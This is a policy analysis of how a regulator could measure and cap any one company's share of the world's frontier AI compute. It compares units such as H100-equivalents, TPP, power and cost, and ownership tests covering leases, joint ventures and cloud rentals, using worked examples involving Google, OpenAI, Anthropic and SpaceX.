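# Measuring an Actor's Share of the World's Frontier AI Compute

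## What a cap on compute share would have to measure

A cap on compute share would forbid any one company or group to hold more than a set fraction of the computing power, or "compute", used for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Compute here means the capacity of a stock of specialized processors, whether or not they are in use. To apply the cap, someone would have to count the group's processors, decide which ones belong to it, and do the same for the rest of the world.

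### From chip designer to user

The processors are AI chips, which are built for training and running AI models. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first developed for drawing images. Researchers started using GPUs to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Today's AI chips have little in common with the chips in a phone or laptop. Nvidia's H100, a well-known example, costs about $40,000, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The same essay explains that a large number of cheap consumer chips is a poor substitute because communication delays and a shortage of memory waste much of their nominal power. It puts the largest training run so far on scattered machines at only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model.

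Developers of leading models need thousands of AI chips working together. They connect the chips with fast networks into a cluster, usually inside one data center, a building with the power supply and cooling the chips require. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest cluster in its dataset as of March 2025. Colossus contained 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost $7 billion, and it drew 300 megawatts, as much electricity as 250,000 households. Performance in that dataset had been doubling every nine months, so such figures quickly become outdated.

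Chip designers such as Nvidia do not manufacture their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes approximately 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a review of ways to verify international AI agreements, lists only three makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and one maker, ASML, of the most advanced lithography machines. Almost every AI chip therefore passes through a handful of factories. These are the best place to count chips, but counts there reveal little about where the chips go next.

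The chips go from the factory to an owner. The largest owners are the hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), which have the biggest fleets of data centers. An owner can use the chips itself or rent them out over the internet as a cloud provider, and the customer may be an AI developer that owns hardly any chips. For example, *AI Neutrality* (2026) describes how OpenAI largely trained the models behind ChatGPT on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centers. Four companies could therefore call the same chip theirs in some sense, since TSMC made it, Nvidia designed and sold it, Microsoft bought it, and OpenAI used it.

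The roles also overlap. Google designs its own AI chips (TPUs), installs them in its own data centers, trains its own models on them and rents some of them to other developers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* points out that hyperscalers supply, compete with and invest in their cloud customers. Even so, a company's share of ownership can differ greatly from its share of use. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the five US hyperscalers own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, get almost all of theirs from hyperscalers and other cloud companies.

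### Why anyone would limit a share

A share cap would aim to stop any single actor from dominating advanced AI. The worry is partly political and partly economic. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a small group, or even one person, could use exclusive access to very capable systems to seize power, and counts the leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable models) among the people most likely to try. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over compute, cloud services and models creates dependencies that smaller firms, public institutions and even governments find hard to escape. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* finds that the seemingly lively market in AI applications rests on a small oligopoly.

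These concerns would justify some limit on dominance, but not obviously a limit on compute. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a feedback loop that links the two. AI systems already help with AI research, and whoever has more chips can run more of this automated research. The research yields better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. An early lead can then widen until those behind have no practical way to catch up. Limiting the size of training runs would not fully break the loop, because the leader could still use its spare chips for research. Limiting the total stock of chips would weaken it. The paper discusses rival states, but the mechanism doesn't require the leader to be a state.

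Compute is also easier to limit than data or algorithms, which are easy to copy and share. Sastry and colleagues point out that large clusters are detectable, an owner can physically keep others away from a chip, computing power can be measured, and a small number of companies dominate key steps in making the chips. They also warn that compute alone does not determine capability. A better algorithm gets more from the same hardware, and some specialized systems need little compute, so a company below the cap could still have the best model.

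A share cap would also not limit the overall pace of AI development. If every chip in the total belongs to someone subject to the cap, a 20% limit guarantees at least five holders, but they could all double their fleets every year without exceeding it. The cap would therefore do little for someone who fears that any sufficiently powerful system will be dangerous.

### Limits on amounts and limits on shares

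Most proposals to limit compute concern absolute amounts. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) uses "cap" for a threshold above which AI development would stop, whoever was doing it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would limit the number of operations in a training run and track chips to check compliance. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls for hard limits on the compute used both to train and to run models. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international agreements. Four set numerical thresholds, all expressed as a number of operations, a processing speed or a number of chips rather than a share of the world's compute.

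Percentages do appear in a few places, but with a different denominator. The nearest thing to a share limit in law was the US government's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which was later rescinded. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) summarizes the rule's main mechanism as "relative shares and absolute caps" on the chips that companies could deploy in each country. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the most trusted companies from the US and its close allies could place up to 7% of their global AI computing capacity in countries around the world. For companies without trusted status, the rule set an absolute limit equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country outside the close allies. Because the 7% was a fraction of the company's own compute, a company with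 4 million GPUs could calculate its allowance of 280,000 from its own records, without knowing how much compute its rivals had.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also includes an option that would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. Auditors inside the company would check the split. This would limit how a company uses its chips but not how many it has.

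Aarne and Petrie suggest capping each state's total deployed data-center compute to preserve a balance of power, and say that tracking chips through the supply chain would be enough to verify compliance, but they give no formula for a share. The essay *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* treats the top developers' share of compute or revenue as a measure of concentration, but doesn't propose limiting it. Groups that campaign against concentration mostly ask for measures other than a cap on compute share. The Future of Life Institute asks for vigorous antitrust enforcement in its *Recommendations for AI Action Plan*, and Forethought's remedies include sharing frontier systems among several parties and buying critical AI from several independent suppliers.

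No published proposal appears to both cap a company's share of the world's AI compute and specify how a regulator would measure that share. The method has to be assembled from work done for export controls, treaty verification, competition policy and market research.

### The formula and what it leaves open

The quantity itself is simple:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{the actor's compute}}{\text{the world total}}$$

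A cap on compute share is harder to enforce than an absolute limit because the regulator also has to measure the world total. To enforce a limit of a million chips, a regulator needs good evidence about one company, but to enforce a limit of 16%, it also needs evidence about everyone else, including foreign companies and governments that have no obligation to report to it. A company's share can also change while the company does nothing. If the world total doubles and the company buys no chips, its share halves. If its rivals scrap their old chips, its share rises, and it might exceed the cap without buying any chips.

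Whether a company complies with a cap can depend heavily on definitions. Suppose the cap is 16% and a company owns chips totaling 3 million H100-equivalents, a unit that measures each chip's speed as a multiple of the H100's. If the world total is 20 million, the company's share is 15% and it complies.

That result depends first on the unit. Suppose the company buys only the newest and fastest models, so that its 3 million H100-equivalents come from 1.5 million chips, while the world's 20 million come from 15 million. Its share is then 10% counted in chips, but 15% counted in H100-equivalents. Both counts are correct, and a company close to the limit would naturally argue for the one that gives it the smaller share.

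The rule would also have to define whose compute counts as the company's. If the company rents out a third of its chips, it runs its own work on only 2 million H100-equivalents, which is again 10%. If it controls another firm that owns half a million more, and the rule treats the group as one actor, the group's share is 17.5%, which is over the cap. A poorly written rule might also count rented chips twice, once for the owner and once for the customer, so that all actors' shares would add up to more than 100%.

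The total also needs a definition. Suppose that 2 million of the 20 million are in chips that are still in warehouses or lack electricity, and that none of these belong to the company. If the rule counts only chips in operation, the total falls to 18 million and the company's share rises to 16.7%, which breaches the cap. Similar choices arise over old chips, smuggled chips and military chips.

Even with all the definitions settled, a regulator would need evidence for the numbers. The sections below cover the unit, the owner and the total, in that order. They then cover what public evidence can establish, how large its errors are, which official records could improve on it, and how a regulator could rule on an imperfect measurement.

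### Evidence and uncertainty

Outsiders can already identify the largest holders of frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. These figures may not be enough to enforce a cap against a company that disputes them, but a government could demand four kinds of better records.

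- A chip registry is an official list of AI chips, their owners and their transfers; the University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence*, a summary of Sastry and colleagues' report, says that regular audits of such a list would show how much compute companies and nations possess at any time.
- Location checks test whether a chip is where its owner says it is, for instance through features built into the chip itself.
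- Cloud customer records, which a know-your-customer rule would oblige providers to keep, identify who rents the chips, a matter that became more pressing in November 2026 when, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported, the US government issued new rules to restrict remote access to advanced chips.
- Data-center reports state how much computing equipment a site contains or how much power it draws, and the Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Submits Recommendations on Cloud and AI Development Act* asks the European Union to require cloud providers to report their compute capacity.

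Even with all four, most of the numbers would remain estimates, and a careful estimator gives a range with each estimate. The ranges below are usually 90% intervals, which the estimator believes have a 90% chance of containing the true value. For example, someone looking at a jar of coins might guess that it holds 400 and be 90% sure that the number is between 300 and 550. If they judge their own uncertainty well and do this for a hundred different jars, about ninety of their ranges will contain the true count. If only sixty do, they are overconfident, even if their single guesses are good.

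The range need not be symmetrical. Epoch AI estimates Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval from 3.1 million to 4.5 million, so the top of the range is 45% above the bottom. Even half that uncertainty would matter in the invented case. If the regulator's 90% interval for the company's holdings ran from 2.6 million to 3.4 million H100-equivalents, and the regulator knew the world total exactly, the interval for the share would run from 13% to 17%. The best estimate of 15% would comply with the 16% cap, but the interval would include shares above it.

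## Choosing a unit for compute

The simplest unit is the chip, but chips differ too much in speed for a count of them to measure compute well. According to Epoch AI, a Siyuan 590 from the Chinese designer Cambricon has about 0.26 times the peak speed of an H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts a GPU in one of Nvidia's GB200 systems at 2.53 times an H100, or nearly ten Siyuans. Chip counts can also understate growth. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were faster.

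Even the word "chip" is ambiguous. In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI interpreted this as 3 million GPUs, each containing two pieces of silicon that Huang had counted separately.

### H100-equivalents

Most public estimates are in H100-equivalents (H100e). The speed they compare is the peak in 8-bit arithmetic, where eight binary digits represent each number:

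$$\text{H100e} = \text{number of chips} \times \frac{\text{peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip}}{1{,}979 \text{ trillion}}$$

A chip's H100-equivalent (H100e) value is its rated speed divided by Nvidia's rating for the H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second for "dense" calculations. Nvidia also advertises a rate twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which half the numbers are zero, so a rule would have to forbid mixing the two. Amazon rates its Trainium2 at 1,299 trillion operations per second, so it counts as 1,299 / 1,979 = 0.66 H100e. Google's TPUv7, at 4,614 trillion, counts as about 2.3.

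Suppose Company A owns three kinds of chip:

- 200,000 H100s × 1 = 200,000 H100e
- 200,000 Trainium2s × 0.66 = 132,000 H100e
- 50,000 TPUv7s × 2.3 = 115,000 H100e

Company A's fleet comes to 447,000 H100e. In this hypothetical world, Company B owns 150,000 GB200s, equivalent to 379,500 H100e, and everyone else owns a combined 2 million H100s. The world total is then 2,826,500 H100e. Company A has 15.8% of it and Company B has 13.4%, so both would comply with a 16% cap. If the rule counted chips instead, Company A would have 17.3% and exceed the cap, while Company B would have 5.8%.

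Anyone who knows which chip models a company owns can do this calculation from the makers' data sheets, if those exist. For Huawei's Ascend 910B, Epoch AI found 16-bit ratings between 280 and 400 trillion operations per second, depending on the variant. It found no published 8-bit rating for the newer 910C, so it assumed twice the 16-bit figure.

### Total processing performance

US export law has its own unit, total processing performance (TPP). As Compute Law Blog sets out the legal formula, TPP is 2 × MacTOPS × the bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step is a multiplication and an addition, hence the 2, and 2 × MacTOPS is normally the figure on the data sheet. For an H100:

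$$1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

A Trainium2 has a TPP of 1,299 × 8 = 10,392. If every chip's TPP came from its 8-bit rating, TPP would be H100e multiplied by 15,832, and every company's share would be the same in both units.

The advantage of TPP is that companies already report it. Under one license exception, BIS, the US export control agency, lets exporters send a single recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP of advanced chips a year (about 1,700 H100s). Applicants for licenses to export AI hardware must add up the TPP of every chip in each item, according to the regulations as reprinted by CustomsMobile. Chip makers help customers with this paperwork. AMD (2026), for example, publishes export compliance figures for its EPYC processors.

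### How the number format moves a share

Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* explains that number formats with fewer bits are less precise but need less storage and computation, and that AI developers have been moving toward them. A regulator therefore has to choose which number format to use when comparing compute.

Switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic would barely change the two companies' shares, because their chips all run about half as fast at 16 bits. The H100's rating falls to about 990 trillion operations per second, the Trainium2's to 667, the TPUv7's to 2,307 and the GB200's from about 5,000 to 2,500. The Trainium2 rises slightly, from 0.66 to 0.67 of an H100, which lifts Company A to 15.9%. The choice matters more for chips with a different ratio between the two ratings. The Siyuan 590's reported figures are 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 345 trillion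 at 16, so it would rise from 0.26 to 0.35 of an H100, and the measured compute of a company that owned nothing else would increase by a third.

A switch to 4-bit arithmetic would have a much larger effect. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, and GPUs in GB200 systems are rated about 10% higher, at roughly 10,000. The H100 and Trainium2 have no 4-bit arithmetic hardware. Neither does the TPUv7, though its successor, the TPUv8i, will, as Bu Shuqing reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. If the rule used the 8-bit speed for chips without 4-bit hardware, much as Epoch AI uses 16-bit ratings for chips that lack 8-bit arithmetic, each GB200 would count as 5.05 H100s. With no change in either company's chips, Company B's share would rise from 13.4% to 23.6%, far above the cap, and Company A's would fall to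 13.9%.

TPP is less sensitive to this choice because it multiplies speed by bit length. A GB200 scores about 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at 8 bits and 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 at 4 bits. The two scores match only when halving the bit length doubles the speed. Nvidia's GB300 runs 8-bit calculations about as fast as the GB200 but 4-bit ones about 50% faster, at roughly 15,000 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 40,000 at 8 bits and 60,000 at 4 bits, and the export rule uses the highest value a chip reaches in any format. If Company B's 150,000 chips were GB300s, the company would still have 13.4% of the world's H100e, but it would have 18.8% of the world's TPP.

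### Power and money

IT power is the electricity that computing equipment uses, without cooling and other building loads. A data center operator can report it without identifying the chips, and it covers chips whose ratings are secret or disputed. Analysts can also use the power a company discloses to estimate which chips it has. The drawback is that newer chips do more computation per watt. By Epoch AI's estimates, an H100 and its share of the server and other equipment need 1,453 watts, while a GB200 needs 2,090 watts. A megawatt supports about 690 H100e of H100s or 1,210 H100e of GB200s. Under a cap on power, a company could replace its H100s with GB200s and get 76% more compute without raising its measured share.

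A rule based on power would also have to specify where power is measured. According to Epoch AI, an entire site may use 1.1 to 1.7 times the power used by its IT equipment, and roughly twice the rated power of the AI chips alone.

Money is a convenient unit because companies already keep audited accounts of it, but prices depend on bargaining power as well as compute. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, which includes Nvidia's profit. Amazon designs the Trainium2 itself and pays about $4,000 for each. At those prices, a billion dollars would buy about 38,000 H100e in H100s or 165,000 H100e in Trainium2s. A spending cap would favor companies that design their own chips, which are among the largest owners of compute.

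The average dollar spent on AI chips has also bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, so a regulator would have to adjust for this before comparing one company's purchases from 2023 with a rival's from 2025. A developer that rents chips pays to use them for some months rather than to own them, so its accounts would combine the price of the chips with electricity, staff and the chip owner's profit.

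The table shows the same two fleets measured in each unit. The power figures use Epoch AI's average for Google's chips rather than a figure specific to the TPUv7. The costs assume $12,000 for a TPUv7 and $37,000 for a GB200, both near the middle of Epoch AI's estimates.

| Unit | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 17.3% | 5.8% |
| Purchase cost | 10.3% | 8.7% |
| IT power | 15.2% | 8.3% |
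| H100e (8-bit) | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| Peak speed at 16 bits | 15.9% | 13.4% |
| Peak speed at 4 bits | 13.9% | 23.6% |

### What peak ratings leave out

H100e and TPP are both based on the speed a chip would reach if its arithmetic units never had to wait, but in practice those units often wait for data from memory. Nvidia's H200 has the same arithmetic rating as the H100, so each counts as one H100e. But the H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 4.8 terabytes per second, while the H100 has 80 gigabytes and reads it at 3.35 terabytes per second, according to SemiAnalysis. The difference matters most when a chip runs a finished model (inference). To write each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip generally has to read the whole model from memory. If the model takes up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read it at most 48 times a second and an H200 at most 69 times.

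Slow links between the chips in a cluster also leave fast processors idle. Large training runs often reach only a third to a half of their chips' combined peak speed, and the fraction depends partly on the engineers' skill. Epoch AI considers H100e most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck.

The errors can be large for inference. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li of Epoch AI (2026) used an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips. Li found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips' inference performance had improved more than their arithmetic ratings, so a company with mostly newer chips probably has a larger share of inference capacity than of H100e.

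A regulator could instead run the same task on every chip and compare the results. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, does something like this. In November 2026, Google published ten MLPerf training results covering both its own TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs (Google, 2026). Measured speeds sometimes roughly match the ratings. For *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis ran the same 8-bit model on several chips. In one setting, according to Bu, a TPUv7 produced 9,364 tokens per second, 5% more than a B200's 8,903. The two chips' 8-bit ratings differ by about 3%.

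Still, a benchmark would make a poor legal unit because the result depends on the model, the number of simultaneous users and, above all, the software. Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) write in *AWS Challenger* that software once held back Amazon's Trainium chips but no longer does. Under a benchmark-based cap, Amazon's share would have risen as its programmers fixed the problem, even if it had added no chips.

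### A unit for a legal rule

A legal unit should let a company calculate its own position in advance and let a regulator check it. TPP does this best because it depends only on the model of chip, it adds up across a fleet, and exporters already have to calculate it. Its "highest value in any format" rule also closes a loophole in H100e, which a designer could exploit by making a chip that is slow at 8 bits and very fast at 4. However, the rule counts a GB300's 4-bit speed, which its owner may be unable to use in training. Most public estimates are in H100e, so the regulator would need to convert chips like the GB300 separately before comparing its figures with those of outsiders.

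Any fixed formula gives companies a reason to design chips that score low but work well. US export controls have already had this effect. The A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower links between chips, met the 2022 limits. The US government banned their export to China a year later, when a rule in the Federal Register, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced the technical criteria. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, Nvidia then brought out the H20, which it designed to stay within the thresholds. The H20's TPP is 2,368, 15% of the H100's, but it has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster, at about 4 terabytes per second. Under a TPP cap, a million H20s would count as 150,000 H100s, but they could read data from memory as fast as 1.2 million H100s.

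IFP's *The H20 Problem* asks the government for a new rule on inference chips. The equivalent for a share cap would be a second limit on a company's share of the world's total memory bandwidth, which a fleet of H20s could exceed even if it stayed within the first limit. The regulator should also test sample chips itself, because Google and Amazon publish the ratings of their own chips and, under a cap, would gain from low ratings for their own chips and high ratings for everyone else's.

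The official table would be long. Epoch AI's hardware database covers more than 180 AI chips, and *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, describes checks of more than 900 products against the export thresholds, including ordinary computer processors that might exceed them. The table would also need new rows several times a year. The B300 arrived in mid-2025, the TPUv7 that November and the Trainium3 that December, and by November 2026 NVIDIA (2026) was publishing benchmark results for its next generation, Vera Rubin. Quarterly updates would probably be enough, and existing rows would change only to correct mistakes.

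Changes to the formula should be much rarer. The US has made such a change before, introducing a new export metric, the gigaflop, in 2007, according to Intel's compliance page. But a new formula can immediately put a company in breach, as Company B's jump from 13.4% to 23.6% shows, so the regulator would need to publish shares under both formulas for a while before the new one took effect.

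## Deciding whose compute it is

A common unit lets a regulator add up different kinds of chips, but the regulator still has to decide whose total a chip counts toward when one company owns it and another uses it.

A cap could use any of five tests:

- Under a legal ownership test, a chip counts for whoever holds title to it.
- Under a long-term lease test, it counts for a company that has leased it for more than a set period, such as a year.
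- Under an operational control test, it counts for whoever can decide what it runs.
- Under an actual use test, it counts for whoever's work it is running.
- Under a common-parent test, the regulator adds together the chips of all companies that have the same ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

The common-parent test only works alongside one of the others, because it groups companies but doesn't connect them to chips.

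### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google at about a quarter of the world total and Meta at roughly 10%, which leaves about 36% for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together.

Shares of compute change when they are measured by who uses the chips instead of who owns them. The table compares the two measures, using Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute each frontier developer used at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e by then, but the percentages are based on the 16 million or so that buyers had probably installed. The ownership column covers the whole company, while the use column covers only its frontier developer.

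| Company (frontier developer) | Owned | Used | 90% interval for use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Google DeepMind) | 25% | 10% | 6–16% |
| OpenAI | almost none | 11% | 8–14% |
| Anthropic | almost none | 7% | 5–11% |
| Meta (Meta Superintelligence Labs) | 10% | 6% | 4–10% |
| SpaceX (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | 3% | 4% | 4–5% |

Under a 16% cap on ownership, Google would be far over the limit, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have very small shares. If the cap applied to developers' use instead, all five developers would comply on the central estimates, and OpenAI would have the largest share. The intervals overlap too much to show whether OpenAI or DeepMind used more, even with the world total fixed at exactly 16 million.

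An ownership cap would also miss the developers whose use is growing fastest. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's stock tripled each year. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic together had a 20% share and that both kept growing at OpenAI's rate. Their combined share would double in two and a half years, even if neither owned any chips.

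The right test depends on the purpose of the cap. If the worry is that smaller firms and governments depend on a few cloud companies, the test should be ownership, because owners set the prices and choose the customers. If the worry is that one developer will pull ahead by automating its own research, the regulator needs to know how much compute that developer can use.

### Special-purpose owners and joint ventures

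Assigning compute to whoever holds legal title may credit it to a company that exists only on paper, though this sounds like the easiest test to apply. Investors often set up a special-purpose vehicle, a company that holds particular assets and borrows against them. Forkast describes vehicles, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, that buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that one of these has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A title test would assign all the chips to the vehicle, which does no AI work, and none to Anthropic. If financiers set up a separate vehicle for every data center, each vehicle could stay far below any plausible cap.

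Joint ventures raise a similar problem. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes chips "informally without strict legal/financial criteria", and warns that developers or outside investors may partly own some of the compute it assigns to a technology company. It gives some of xAI's data centers and Meta's planned Hyperion site as examples. Informal attribution is reasonable for research, but a company facing a penalty would want to know exactly how the regulator had divided the chips.

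Suppose a technology company owns 20% of a joint venture with 1 million H100e and uses all of it, while outside investors own the other 80%. The company also has 2.4 million H100e outside the venture, and the world total is 20 million. Under a rule that divides the venture's chips by ownership stake, the company has 2.6 million H100e, or 13% of the total. Under a rule that assigns all the chips to the partner that uses them, it has 3.4 million, or 17%, which would exceed a 16% cap. Dividing by stake would encourage companies to bring in passive investors, because the investors' portion of the chips would not count toward the company's share even if the company used all of them.

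The common-parent test works well for ordinary subsidiaries. It would stop Google from presenting DeepMind as a separate 10% holder, or SpaceX from moving chips into a new wholly owned company. It doesn't cover entities that no single company controls, and it handles minority stakes poorly.

Anthropic is the clearest case. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, supply its compute, sell its models and compete with it (Rijo 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). Its business partners mostly hold a class of stock with no vote except where the law requires one. Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue targets (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). None of the three is Anthropic's parent in the usual sense, but all have some influence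 over it.

If the rule ignored minority stakes, a cloud company could fund and supply several developers, each with its own allowance under the cap. If it attributed all of Anthropic's compute to every large investor, the same 7% would count toward the totals of three rivals, even though they can't direct Anthropic's work and don't coordinate with each other on it. The rule would need a threshold for influence, as banking and broadcasting rules already have, and investors would then have a reason to stay just below it.

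### Leases and capacity that doesn't exist yet

Assigning compute to whoever leases it would capture much of what is missed by assigning it to the legal owner. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic began signing leases around the end of September 2026 for a program it calls Anthropic Direct. Partners find the site and power and run the data center, while Anthropic leases the compute for five years, at a total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. In a separate agreement, an Anthropic subsidiary leases chips from Broadcom and can cover up to $42 billion of the rent by issuing notes instead of paying cash. Anthropic would for practical purposes have all these chips for years without owning any of them.

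The test depends heavily on how the rule measures a lease's length. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), describes a deal to supply Anthropic with compute for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, which either side could end on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, found that the companies had enlarged the deal by October to as much as $120.5 billion, over terms that extend into 2029. Either side can give notice from January 2027 for one agreement and from March 2027 for the other, so both could be over by the end of May 2027.

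One of the largest compute deals in the world could be read as a three-year lease or as one that lasts a few months, depending on whether the rule counts the period after either side may cancel. If the rule left that period out and set the minimum at a year, it would exclude the deal. A developer could then rent all its compute on 90-day terms and keep renewing, and none of it would count toward the developer's share. Counting the longest term that a contract allows would close this gap, as would counting any rental that has lasted a year. The rule would also have to cover contracts that the parties call "cloud services" rather than leases.

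The regulator would need the contracts themselves to apply such a rule. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and identified eighteen relationships. Each side named the other in only four of them. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, for example, but its prospectus doesn't mention the company.

Many signed leases are for capacity that doesn't exist yet. As of June 30, 2026, Anthropic had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started, but it had spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of the year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Anthropic's strategy is to secure buildings early and commit to chips later, so in some cases nobody has chosen the chips yet, and converting the lease value into H100e would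 be guesswork.

Some of the capacity may never arrive. In *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), Cape Fear Advisors reported that Anthropic's commitments of every kind totaled about $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that was for arrangements that someone could still terminate or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier raising the money to build.

Counting future chips would also distort a company's present share. A company might use 2 million of the world's 20 million H100e and have contracts for another 3 million. If the regulator adds the contracted chips to the company's compute but not to the world total, the company's share rises from 10% to 25%. By the time those chips are running, the world total might be 50 million, and the company's 5 million would still be 10%.

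A rule should therefore count a chip only once it exists, but unbuilt capacity is still useful as a warning. Anthropic procures compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, so a regulator that could read its contracts could warn of a breach about a year ahead.

### The Colossus 1 rental

In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity of Colossus 1, the original Colossus cluster in Memphis, which had grown to more than 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX had by then acquired xAI and owned the site. Epoch AI estimates the cluster's capacity at about 276,000 H100e. On the end-of-2025 figures, a transfer of that size would raise Anthropic's share of use from 7.4% to 9.2% and cut SpaceXAI's from 4.0% to 2.2%, but SpaceX's share of ownership would not change.

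The answer is less obvious under an operational control test. Anthropic decides what the chips do from day to day. It says in its prospectus that it manages compute from all its suppliers as "a single, fungible pool", and it has built software that assigns work to different kinds of chips across its cloud providers. But SpaceX can take the capacity back with notice. Cape Fear Advisors reported that SpaceX told the US securities regulator it could easily find other customers or use the chips for its own models if the deal ended.

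"Control" could mean the ability to direct a chip today or the power to reclaim it later. The power to reclaim chips also matters for a cap meant to prevent a sudden lead, especially when the notice period is only 90 days. A rule could count chips as the owner's if the owner can reclaim them within, say, six months. The owner could respond by signing longer contracts, which would at least give its customer more security.

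Even then, an owner may not be able to fully use the compute it recovers. According to a Bloomberg report summarized in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), SpaceX rented out Colossus 1 after communication delays and mismatched chips made it hard to link the site to its other data centers. If so, the cluster's full H100e figure would overstate what it added to SpaceX's own work.

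Rentals can also form chains. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller specialist cloud companies and then rents it to its own customers. Google rents chips to Anthropic and has agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX starting in October 2026. A use test should follow the chain to the last customer, but each provider may know only the next company in the chain, which is a problem for customer identity checks.

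### Models that a cloud partner serves

A business can buy access to an OpenAI model from OpenAI or from Microsoft, which runs the model on its own chips. Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It isn't obvious whether the chips a cloud company uses to run a developer's model should count toward the developer's total or the cloud company's.

Epoch AI estimates that counting the compute partners use to serve a developer's models can change the developer's total by around 10 to 25%. Epoch AI follows the companies' accounts, which differ on this. It includes this compute in Anthropic's total because Anthropic records all the revenue from partner-served models and pays for the compute. It leaves the chips behind Microsoft's service out of OpenAI's total because, until 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20% of the revenue from that service and did not pay for the chips.

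A regulator would have to treat both companies alike. If it counted the compute that partners use to serve the companies' models, OpenAI's total might rise by as much as a quarter, from 1.74 million to 2.18 million H100e (13.6% of the operating world total). If it excluded that compute, Anthropic's total would fall by about a tenth, from 1.19 million to 1.07 million H100e (6.7%).

Accounting is a poor basis for the rule because companies can change their accounting by renegotiating contracts. In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft revised their deal, and OpenAI stopped receiving any share of the revenue from its models that Microsoft serves. A rule based on revenue would have immediately removed the chips Microsoft uses to serve those models from OpenAI's total, even though they were still running OpenAI's models.

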